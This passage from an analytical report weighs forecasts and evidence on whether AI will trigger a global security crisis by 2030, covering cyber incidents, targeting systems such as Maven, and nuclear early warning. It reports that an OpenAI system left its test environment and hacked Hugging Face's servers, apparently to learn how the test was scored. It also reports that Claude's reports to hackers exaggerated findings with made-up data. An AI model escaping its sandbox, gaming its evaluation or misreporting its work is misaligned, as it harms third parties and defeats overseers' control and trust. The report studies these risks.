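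Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately turning AI into a weapon. This ranking doesn't show how much each cause contributes to the overall probability, but a good part of that probability must come from accidents that would never become global security events.

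LEAP's forecasters also expect cybercrime to keep growing. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert predicts $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. These medians imply growth of about 14% and 22% a year, so even with rapid AI progress, the median expert expects losses to grow more slowly than the roughly 27% a year reported from 2022 to 2025. Losses can also grow very large without causing an international crisis when they are spread over many separate frauds.

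### Slow and rapid AI, and a misreported result

LEAP asked for separate forecasts of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, depending on how fast AI advances. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the risk as about five times higher in the rapid scenario, which matches the forecasts for 2050 (5% against 1%) and 2100 (10% against 2%). For 2030, the risk is more than 12 times higher in the rapid scenario (1% against 0.08%).

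Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether harm could reach catastrophic scale, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Those smaller disasters matter more than the catastrophe for a forecast about 2030, because one serious enough to make several governments act would probably count as a global security event. A forecaster could consistently consider such a disaster likely while giving the larger catastrophe almost no chance.

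With a 25% chance of rapid progress and a 75% chance of slow progress, the overall chance of the larger catastrophe by 2030 is 0.31%. With the percentages swapped, it is 0.77%. (A middle scenario would probably give something in between.)

These weights can't be taken directly from an earlier LEAP result, which was easy to misunderstand and which the institute itself initially misreported. Its summary of the first surveys gave the average expert's probability of rapid progress by 2030 as 23%, and of slow progress as 28%. But the experts had estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality.

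Critics pointed out that this is a forecast of a vote share, not a probability. Someone who is 99% sure that 30% of panellists will choose the slow scenario answers 30%, and so does someone who is only 51% sure. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might give that candidate an 80% chance of victory. The institute corrected its report, which now presents the 23% as the share of panellists expected to choose the rapid scenario.

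After the correction, there is no simple way to turn the 23% into a probability of rapid progress. The figure also dates from 2025, and AI has since progressed faster than the panel expected. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, one model soon reached a score on hard programming problems that the median expert had predicted for the end of 2030. That is a reason to give the rapid scenario more weight, though the scenario also requires abilities other than programming.

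### Two smaller forecasting groups

Sentinel is a team that searches the news for early signs of global catastrophes. Sempere (2026) reports that in April its forecasters gave a 14% chance of a cyberattack or cyber campaign causing more than $15 billion in damage within a year, with a range from 5% to 25%. They gave a 5% chance of damage of at least $78 billion, and a 1.6% chance of an attack after which the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would fall by 27% or more within ten trading days.

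An attack carried out entirely by people would count, so this isn't strictly a forecast about AI. But it came while banks and governments were examining the risks from Anthropic's Mythos model, and Sempere presents it as partly a response to such developments.

The forecasters cited three computer worms, Klez, Sobig and Mydoom, as precedents for damage above $15 billion. If there were no others from 2000 to 2025, the base rate is 3 in 26 years, or about 12% a year, which is close to their 14%. But all three spread in the early 2000s, when email was becoming popular and many people had little protection. The long-run average is too low if AI is creating another period like that, or too high if companies have since become much better at containing attacks.

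A steady 5% a year comes to about 19% over four years, which is close to the MIT panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Sentinel's $78 billion threshold is also not far below $100 billion. I would not give the match much weight, because the year after Mythos may be unusually dangerous and Sentinel also counts attacks in which AI made no difference.

In October 2024, seven members of Samotsvety, another small forecasting group, estimated the chance that various kinds of catastrophe would directly kill more than a million people in any single year of the next ten. The MIT study used the same death threshold, but events could also qualify through financial or intangible harm. Under Samotsvety's rules, deaths from an AI-invented biological weapon used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war, so adding those categories together would count the same catastrophe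 more than once.

For the more subjective risks, Samotsvety combined its members' answers using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme answers less influence than an ordinary average does. For three forecasts of 1%, 5% and 50%, the ordinary average is about 19%, the geometric method gives about 7%, and the median is 5%. The choice of method alone can therefore change a panel's headline figure by a factor of nearly four.

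Samotsvety's work is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the frontier models of the past two years. In an earlier exercise in 2022, almost all of its forecasters gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, but that forecast is of little use for estimating the risk by 2030. Samotsvety and Sentinel are also not independent, since Sempere co-wrote earlier work for Samotsvety and the 2024 exercise included a discussion of what its results meant for Sentinel.

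### Why the MIT and LEAP figures look alike

| Forecast | What would count | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, weapons and cyberattacks | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | Late 2030 | 21% (mean); 12% with mitigations |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI-driven harm event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2031 | About 15% to 18% (from medians) |
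| Forecasting Research Institute, global AI catastrophe | More than a tenth of humanity dead | 2030 | 0.08% (slow AI) to 1% (rapid AI) (medians) |
| Sempere, cyberattack with or without AI | More than $15 billion in damage | April 2027 | 14% |

The gap between 50 deaths and a million matters less if most of the probability comes from financial loss, for which both panels use a threshold of $100 billion. But they probably counted losses differently. LEAP asked about an event, whereas Saeri and colleagues raised their threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cause more damage than that every year, which suggests they were counting the total from many incidents.

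At least one expert seems to have thought about it the same way, writing that it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. At that rate, the cost would reach $100 billion in five years without anything that looked like a catastrophe. On LEAP's slow-progress forecast, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI from 2026 onwards would pass that total sooner, during 2029, though AI would be responsible for only some of them.

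The top level of the MIT scale also includes other kinds of catastrophe, such as several countries losing electricity, civil wars, and a total surveillance state. If AI caused a grid failure like the one that cut off electricity across Spain and Portugal in April 2025, some experts might call it catastrophic even with few deaths. The top level for democratic norms is much more severe, "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". LEAP's experts don't seem to expect anything close to that by 2030. Even with rapid AI progress, they gave only about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that three or more would.

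The answer format may also have raised the MIT figures. An expert with no idea how bad a risk might be could spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels, which would put 20% on catastrophe. The panel did not simply do this, since its average severity for weapons and cyberattacks was 3.49 out of 5 and an even spread would give 3. But the format could still have pulled uncertain experts towards 20%. Dividing AI risk into 24 questions probably raised the figures too. People tend to judge an outcome more likely when they consider its causes one at a time, because each question brings a particular cause to mind.

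The MIT figures are also means, while LEAP's are medians. Answers on weapons and cyberattacks varied widely, so a median for that risk might well have been below LEAP's 15%.

Recruitment probably matters too, although it is harder to say how much. Some of the MIT experts volunteered, and only 163 (20%) of the 826 whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. People who choose to specialise in a risk may also consider it more dangerous than others do, but this wasn't always the case. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all 272 experts chose their top three concerns, yet the experts who knew most about it rated it only twentieth for severity. The specialists and the whole panel largely agreed about weapons and cyberattacks, which were the most common top concern, chosen by 27%, and among the highest for severity.

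The scenario wording may account for the largest measurable difference. The 21% estimate assumes that nobody adds AI-specific safeguards for five years, whereas LEAP's forecasters could allow for whatever they expected governments and companies to do. That assumption has already failed, since the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimate falls to 12%, but experts imagined different policies, so the comparable number could be anywhere between 12% and 21%. More than a year of the five has also passed without a clear catastrophe of this kind, and at a steady rate a 21% risk would now have fallen to about 16%.

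Saeri and colleagues defend their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", citing a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a true figure of 2% would be consistent with an estimate of 21%. That may be good enough for deciding which risks deserve attention, the study's main purpose, but it is not precise enough to estimate the chance of a crisis by 2030.

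LEAP's figure is the better starting point for that because it comes from a single question about a single event, put to a panel that includes forecasters with a proven record. But it needs adjusting down because it includes domestic accidents, and up because it leaves out crises that cause few deaths and little damage, such as a nuclear standoff over a false AI warning.

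## Cyber incidents on record and how one could become an international crisis

Cyberattacks were high on LEAP's list of likely causes of AI harm, but the incidents on record show only the early steps by which a software flaw could lead to an international crisis. AI systems have found flaws, built attacks and broken into real networks, but none of the best-documented cases destroyed anything on a national scale or led governments into a confrontation.

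| Stage | Evidence that AI has helped | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Strong, mostly from defenders | How many flaws attackers find and keep to themselves |
| Building an attack | A few cases, one of them criminal | How often attackers use AI without leaving signs of it |
| Getting in | Two well-documented incidents, in 2025 and 2026 | The success rate over all attempts |
| Causing damage | Almost none | Whether AI can make damage wider or longer-lasting |
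| Attribution | Investigators have used AI to analyse evidence | Whether AI makes attackers harder to identify |
| Government response | None | How leaders would react to an attack that no person ordered |

An attack has to succeed at the early stages before the later ones matter, so progress at one stage can be offset at another. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a formula of this kind, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. If AI raised all three by half, the risk would more than triple. But if it tripled the threat and also helped defenders cut vulnerability by two-thirds, the risk would stay the same.

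### From finding flaws to getting in

Researchers and software makers register security flaws on a public list, where each flaw gets an identifier. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the total for 2026 had reached 100,222 by 13 November, according to VulnCheck, a company that sells data on such flaws. Another count was slightly lower, at 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new entries to people searching code with AI. Both counts exceed the roughly 66,000 that FIRST, an association of security teams, forecast in mid-year for the whole of 2026 (APNIC, *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch*, 2026).

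Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, notes that the list has also grown because more organisations can now issue identifiers. That probably explains little of the increase during 2026. The monthly count rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, in *Google*), and a change in who can issue identifiers is unlikely to double it in seven months.

Most of these flaws never lead to an attack. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares the number of flaws that VulnCheck newly lists as exploited with the number published in the same period. This ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026 and was still about 1.4% in mid-November.

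The number of exploited flaws has risen sharply, even though the percentage has stayed steady. VulnCheck added 884 to its list in 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026) and 1,363 between January and mid-November 2026. Garrity counted only 495 in the first half of 2026, so the monthly pace seems to have risen from about 83 to nearly 200 in the second half. Some of that jump may come from VulnCheck adding older attacks late, but it still weakens Garrity's mid-year finding that exploitation was growing much more slowly than the number of flaws.

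There is less evidence about AI building attacks. In May 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group, a team that tracks hackers, reported its first case of criminals using an attack that it believed they had developed with AI. The attack exploited a previously unknown software flaw, and the criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), their own errors probably interfered with the plan, and the software's maker has since fixed the flaw.

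AI's ability to break into real networks is better documented. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025, disclosed that November and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

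Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but that figure doesn't measure how much the campaign depended on AI. People chose the targets, built the system that directed the model and approved the most important steps. The model's reports also exaggerated its findings and sometimes included made-up data, so the hackers had to check them.

This supervision took them little time. In one example, they spent two to ten minutes on a sequence that took the model one to four hours. Even if each hour of AI work needed ten minutes of attention, one person could keep six intrusions going at once. The group had ample resources and mostly used standard tools that anyone can obtain, so it could probably have attacked some of these organisations without AI, but it would have struggled to attack as many at the same time.

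No person chose the target of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system left its test environment, discovered an unknown flaw and got into Hugging Face's servers. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. AI had therefore completed the first three stages without a human attacker, but its goal did not require it to destroy data or shut anything down.

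### Damage, blame and government response

The closest thing to a test of mass damage came on 21 October 2026, when the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The news leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would act before the fixes were in place. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

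SC Media UK noted in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks. It's hard to tell whether the fixes and precautions prevented a disaster or people had overestimated the danger. Either way, the precautions disrupted some of the world's best-known websites.

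The next scare involved no known attack. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the US director of national intelligence blamed the agency's outage on efforts to patch software flaws.

These faults happened in peacetime, so officials could wait for engineers to find the causes. If the same faults had occurred while US and Chinese warships were facing each other near Taiwan, some officials would have suspected the first attack of a war. They might have had to decide how to respond before anyone knew what had gone wrong. AI could contribute to such a crisis just by increasing the number of emergency patches, and therefore of unexplained failures.

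AI could make attribution easier or harder. Anthropic could see what the hackers had asked its model to do, evidence that investigators of an ordinary break-in rarely have. Its team also used Claude extensively to analyse the data. Hackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers don't leave such a record with an AI company.

An accident like the one at Hugging Face poses a different problem, because knowing whose system broke in doesn't show whether anyone intended it to. OpenAI itself disclosed that break-in, and the victim was another company. If a Chinese laboratory's AI agents broke into a US military network in the same way, US officials might have only the laboratory's word that nobody had ordered it.

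After the Hugging Face break-in, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI Following AI*. California sued the company on 16 November. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

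The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which Bonta argues makes the company a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the case appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Two rival governments in a crisis would not have the years a court can take to work out who was responsible, or a judge they both trusted.

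### How far a cyber event would have to grow

NotPetya is the usual benchmark for a destructive cyberattack. Russian military intelligence released it against Ukraine in June 2017, and it spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, or roughly $13 billion in 2026 prices. An attack would have to do seven or eight times as much damage to reach the $100 billion threshold that LEAP and the MIT study use.

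The shipping company Maersk estimated its loss from NotPetya at up to $300 million. An attack would have to do that much damage to more than 330 companies to reach $100 billion. Some of the email worms of the early 2000s have higher damage estimates, but these depend heavily on guesses about lost working time. Even the estimate for Mydoom in 2004, about $38 billion, is well under half the threshold.

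AI could help an attack grow by reaching more organisations or disrupting them for longer. An attack with three times as many victims as NotPetya, each losing two and a half times as much, would be about large enough. None of the incidents above shows AI doing either. NotPetya also spread from computer to computer without AI, so the scale of a future attack would not by itself show that AI played a significant role. Investigators would need evidence that AI had found the flaw the attack exploited, adapted the attack as it spread or obstructed the recovery.

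A cyberattack can become a global security event even if it causes far less than $100 billion in damage. NotPetya arguably did, since it crossed borders and several governments publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack. The United States later imposed sanctions and charged Russian officers, but nobody responded with military force.

At least one state has responded to hacking with force. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas's hackers were using, though the two sides were already exchanging fire. The two cases suggest that an attack's target and timing matter more than its financial cost. An attack that did $1 billion of damage to missile-warning systems during a military stand-off would be more dangerous than a wave of fraud that cost $50 billion.

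### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

People who think AI favours attackers usually first cite the speed of attacks. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Cornelißen cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that 88% of attacks for which someone had published sample code began within 48 hours of the code's release.

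The number of attacks is growing too. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that attackers exploited 146 newly disclosed high-severity flaws in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Google counted 141 new flaws exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a yearly pace about two-thirds higher.

These figures don't isolate AI's effect. When the number of published flaws surges, more of the flaws available to attackers are recent, and that alone can shorten the median time to exploitation. The increase Rapid7 reported also came before the 2026 surge. Greig reports that Google's researchers think hackers are getting better at using AI to exploit flaws that already have a fix, but they describe some of this only as a possibility.

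The claim that AI lets less skilled people carry out serious attacks has weaker support. Anthropic concludes from the 2025 campaign that less experienced groups might now be able to do the same, but the group it caught was professional and well funded. The criminals in Google's May case may be a better example of what less skilled attackers can do with AI, but they seem to have botched the attack.

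Garrity, by contrast, argues that defenders currently gain more from AI than attackers do and that people have overhyped the danger. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI's help, which is close to the rate for all flaws. In the first half of 2026, about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, much as in the two previous years.

But the people who reported the 1,061 flaws wanted them fixed. A criminal or spy who uses AI to find a flaw has good reason to keep it secret. The 1.3% therefore shows that AI-assisted research by defenders hasn't produced unusually dangerous disclosures, but it is weak evidence of what attackers can do with the same tools.

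The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a discussion among about 50 experts in July 2025. They broadly agreed that AI had not yet changed the balance between attack and defence, partly because criminals were already making plenty of money with older methods. One participant expected AI to let defenders fix flaws too quickly for attackers to keep up, but thought defenders would remain much weaker against attempts to deceive people. The discussion took place before Anthropic detected the espionage campaign and a year before the break-in at Hugging Face, so it is weak evidence about the balance now.

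The balance could also change over the next few years. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), who runs Google's security products business, expects software to become harder to attack than ever as developers build AI checks into their work, but warns of a "critical window of risk" before then. Even if defenders eventually gain the advantage, much of the time before the end of 2030 could fall within that window.

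How long it lasts depends largely on patching, which lags behind the discovery of flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, with 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

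The 0.6% fix rate those numbers suggest is too low, because software maintainers had not yet received most of the findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, counts 4,866 findings that were reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, which would make the rate for reported findings about 4%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the record leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. So the true rate is higher, but nobody outside those companies can say by how much.

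Much of the delay comes from deciding which reports are real. Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations, writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that assessing a report takes hours or days, while fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. AI tools are good at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether a bug threatens security.

Better filtering could relieve some of the pressure on maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. But this filtering requires work by large companies, and many small projects have nobody to do it for them.

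Delays in fixing a flaw matter more when several people can find it. Stenberg reports that maintainers receive duplicate bug reports because different people run the same tools. Attackers with similar tools can presumably find the same unfixed bugs, even if nobody has published them.

A fix also works only once people install it. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, but the order doesn't apply to water utilities, hospitals or local governments. AI could make well-staffed technology companies safer while leaving slower organisations worse off, and an attack on enough of them could still cause an international crisis.

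### What incident records leave out

Many companies and governments keep intrusions secret, and spies try to keep victims from noticing them. The Google Threat Intelligence Group says that its record of attacks on previously unknown flaws may be incomplete and that its figures can change as past incidents come to light. Totals also depend heavily on who counts. Google counted 127 flaws disclosed and exploited in 2025, while VulnCheck's figure works out at about 480 if attackers exploited 1% of that year's flaws by December.

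AI use is even harder to count than attacks. Google inferred it in the May case from signs in the code, including a severity score that the AI model had made up. A more careful criminal would have deleted those signs. If investigators recognise AI's involvement in only one case out of 20, the real number of cases is about 20 times the known number. Investigators could also overestimate AI's role, because many programmers now write ordinary code with AI, and traces of it in an attack don't show that the attackers needed its help.

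Most of the detailed accounts also come from companies with an interest in how people interpret them. Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, yet it suggests that its case probably reflects how attackers use other companies' models. Its report describes Claude as powerful enough to do the work of skilled hackers and recommends AI for defence, which is useful publicity for a company that sells AI. VulnCheck charges customers for help deciding which flaws to fix first, so it benefits if they believe that most flaws don't matter. California says in its lawsuit that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company lacks transparency, while OpenAI points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July.

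These gaps are less serious for the largest attacks. No government could hide a week-long blackout across three countries the way a bank can hide a data theft. If attackers had used AI to cause damage on that scale, the public would know about the damage but might not know that AI was involved. Intruders could more easily hide access they have not yet used. Anthropic found evidence that the group behind the 2025 campaign had passed lasting access to other teams, but it did not say what those teams did with it.

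## Military AI in current wars, simulated crises and US–China rivalry

Armed forces have used AI to help choose targets in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. AI sped up this work and let fewer people do more of it, but there is little public evidence that it decided how any of these wars went. Experiments with simulated crises test how AI models behave when they play national leaders, which these wars can't show. The results depend heavily on the rules of each game, so they are more useful for finding dangerous tendencies than for estimating how likely a war is.

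### AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Much of this work involves decision-support systems, which analyse data and suggest actions that people can accept or reject. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes three systems that Ukraine uses (Delta, GisArta and Kropyva) to combine reports from battlefield sensors and recommend what to do. In Gaza, Israel used the Gospel and Lavender systems to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants.

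Early reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to review each of Lavender's suggestions. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike. People set that threshold, but AI still matters because it can produce long lists. If commanders accept 90% confidence and the figure is accurate, a list of 100 people contains about 10 mistakes and a list of 10,000 contains about 1,000.

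Drones in Ukraine use AI more narrowly, with image-recognition software that lets them keep flying towards a target the pilot has already chosen if jamming cuts the radio link. Both sides are developing this software, and both can also avoid jamming by steering drones through fibre-optic cables, so AI has probably not given either a lasting advantage. Kahn and colleagues cite "The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet", a 2025 assessment from the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank.

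In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that puts intelligence and strike planning on one screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the US think tank CSIS, explains that Maven takes in satellite images, drone video, radar and other data, and that image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets for analysts to check. An officer selects a target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and then reviews the damage.

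Language models let officers query the data in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude has done this work in Maven. Claude is only one part of a larger system, as Defense One (2026) stresses, so it would be misleading to say that a chatbot chose the targets.

The US military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its Iran operations, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, calling the attack nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq. If Cooper was counting targets, US forces hit about 500 in 2003 without Maven, and the increase was about twofold.

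Staffing could explain the difference. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. Maven may therefore have allowed far fewer people to plan a huge attack, rather than making such an attack possible for the first time.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 340 a day. That count doesn't measure what the US attacks achieved. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance (Al-Monitor, 2026).

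The best-known failure came on the first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab. Reported death tolls range from 150 to 175, including at least 123 children. In March, US officials told the New York Times that new technology had probably not caused the error. In September, a Bloomberg investigation drew on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review and gave a different account. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists the reported causes as flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI, so its headline overstates AI's part.

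凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays American coverage, explains how the US mistakenly struck an Iranian primary school. US intelligence had listed the site as military years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that did not connect to the main military database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

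The false record was older than Maven, so the strike might have happened without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after its planners relied on outdated maps. But an analyst with an hour to review the school might have checked a recent photograph. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and begun using more AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The added checks could catch similar errors, or staff could come to trust them as much as some trusted Maven.

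### Whether these wars already settle the question

The Iran war is a global security event, and AI plays a significant role in such an event if it changes how large the event becomes. If Maven allowed the United States to hit 1,000 targets on the first day when it would otherwise have hit 500, the answer to this report's question is already yes.

The case against is that the United States could have fought a similar campaign without Maven. It already had the missiles and aircraft, and it could have assigned thousands more people to targeting, as it did in 2003. After three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, which a larger staff might have managed. A faster start could also have brought forward attacks that would have happened anyway, leaving the total destruction much the same.

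The case that AI played a significant role is fairly strong for the size of the opening attack, because finding and training those extra people would have taken time. The case is weak for the war's origins and result. No public evidence suggests that AI led Washington to attack, and even a detailed count of targets couldn't show that AI changed how the war ended. For people who consider the size of the opening attack enough, the answer is already yes. For everyone else, the question is whether AI will cause a crisis, turn one into a war or determine who wins.

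### How AI could turn a crisis into a war

Most of the US practitioners surveyed in 2026 thought AI would make escalation between the United States and China more likely, and their main military worry was speed. Cooper says AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reports. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but twenty teams working in parallel would have about 29 minutes for each target, and planners can approve many targets weeks in advance. The time pressure is worse for targets that appear during the fighting.

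When one side can act faster in a crisis, the other side also has less time to decide. If a government believes that its rival could find and destroy its missile launchers within an hour, it has less than an hour to decide whether to use them. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues that leaders could feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand what is happening. The argument is plausible, but Garcia gives no example of AI causing this.

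Over-trust in AI is easier to test. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most trials they then saw a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's suggestion 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the other participants.

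Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers estimate from a statistical model that the rate was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Training may explain the cadets' lower rate, but 8% is still high when the task is deciding whom to shoot. The experiment also tested only whether people follow bad advice. Automation bias includes failing to act because a machine gave no alert, which is closer to what reportedly went wrong at Minab.

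More accurate AI won't necessarily solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research in which people made more of these errors when a system was consistently accurate. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch 90% of the errors, so that 1% of its outputs are uncaught errors. If the system improves to being wrong 2% of the time, but its users relax and catch only half of the errors, the rate of uncaught errors is still 1%.

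Too little trust in an automated system can be just as deadly as too much. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

Autonomous systems could also clash. Two patrol boats could collide if each is programmed to move closer when a foreign vessel approaches, even though the rule is harmless when only one boat follows it. Rival navies can't test for this together because they keep their software secret. Still, a collision between two uncrewed boats kills nobody, which makes it easier for leaders to back down. In June 2019 Iran shot down a US drone, and Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

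The danger grows when commanders let machines fire without human approval. They already do this with some air defences, because a person can't react quickly enough to many incoming missiles. In 2003 US Patriot batteries, which rely heavily on automation, shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq and killed three airmen. If those aircraft had belonged to a rival at peace with the United States, the same mistake could have started a war.

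How much authority to delegate to AI is now a political dispute. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use" of Claude, and the company refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. CSIS reports that the Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, while SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to provide their technology on classified networks.

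### Nuclear command and control

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying words, to leave any choice about nuclear use to people. The other two are Israel and North Korea. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a joint statement to the same effect in November 2024. These promises cover only the final decision, and no government lets its rivals inspect its launch systems to check them.

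They also do not rule out AI in the work that comes before a launch decision. Garcia's concerns include AI in early warning, intelligence analysis and missile defence.

Suppose a warning system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm once in 100,000 days. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 9% chance of being real, and leaders should doubt it. In a crisis, when the daily chance of attack might be one in a thousand, the chance that an alarm is real rises to about 99%.

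But the system may also be less reliable in a crisis. Garcia points out that AI can behave unpredictably in situations unlike those in its training data, and nobody has data from a nuclear war. If unusual troop movements raised the false-alarm rate to one in a thousand days, the chance that an alarm was real would be only 50%, and leaders who still believed it was 99% might launch.

Many specialists fear an accident more than a deliberate attack because such a mistake is possible. The prospect of retaliation gives leaders a powerful reason not to start a nuclear war, but a leader who thinks enemy missiles are already on their way may see much less to lose. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported several US missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. A system that combined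 many sources into a single confident assessment could hide the details that make someone like Petrov suspicious.

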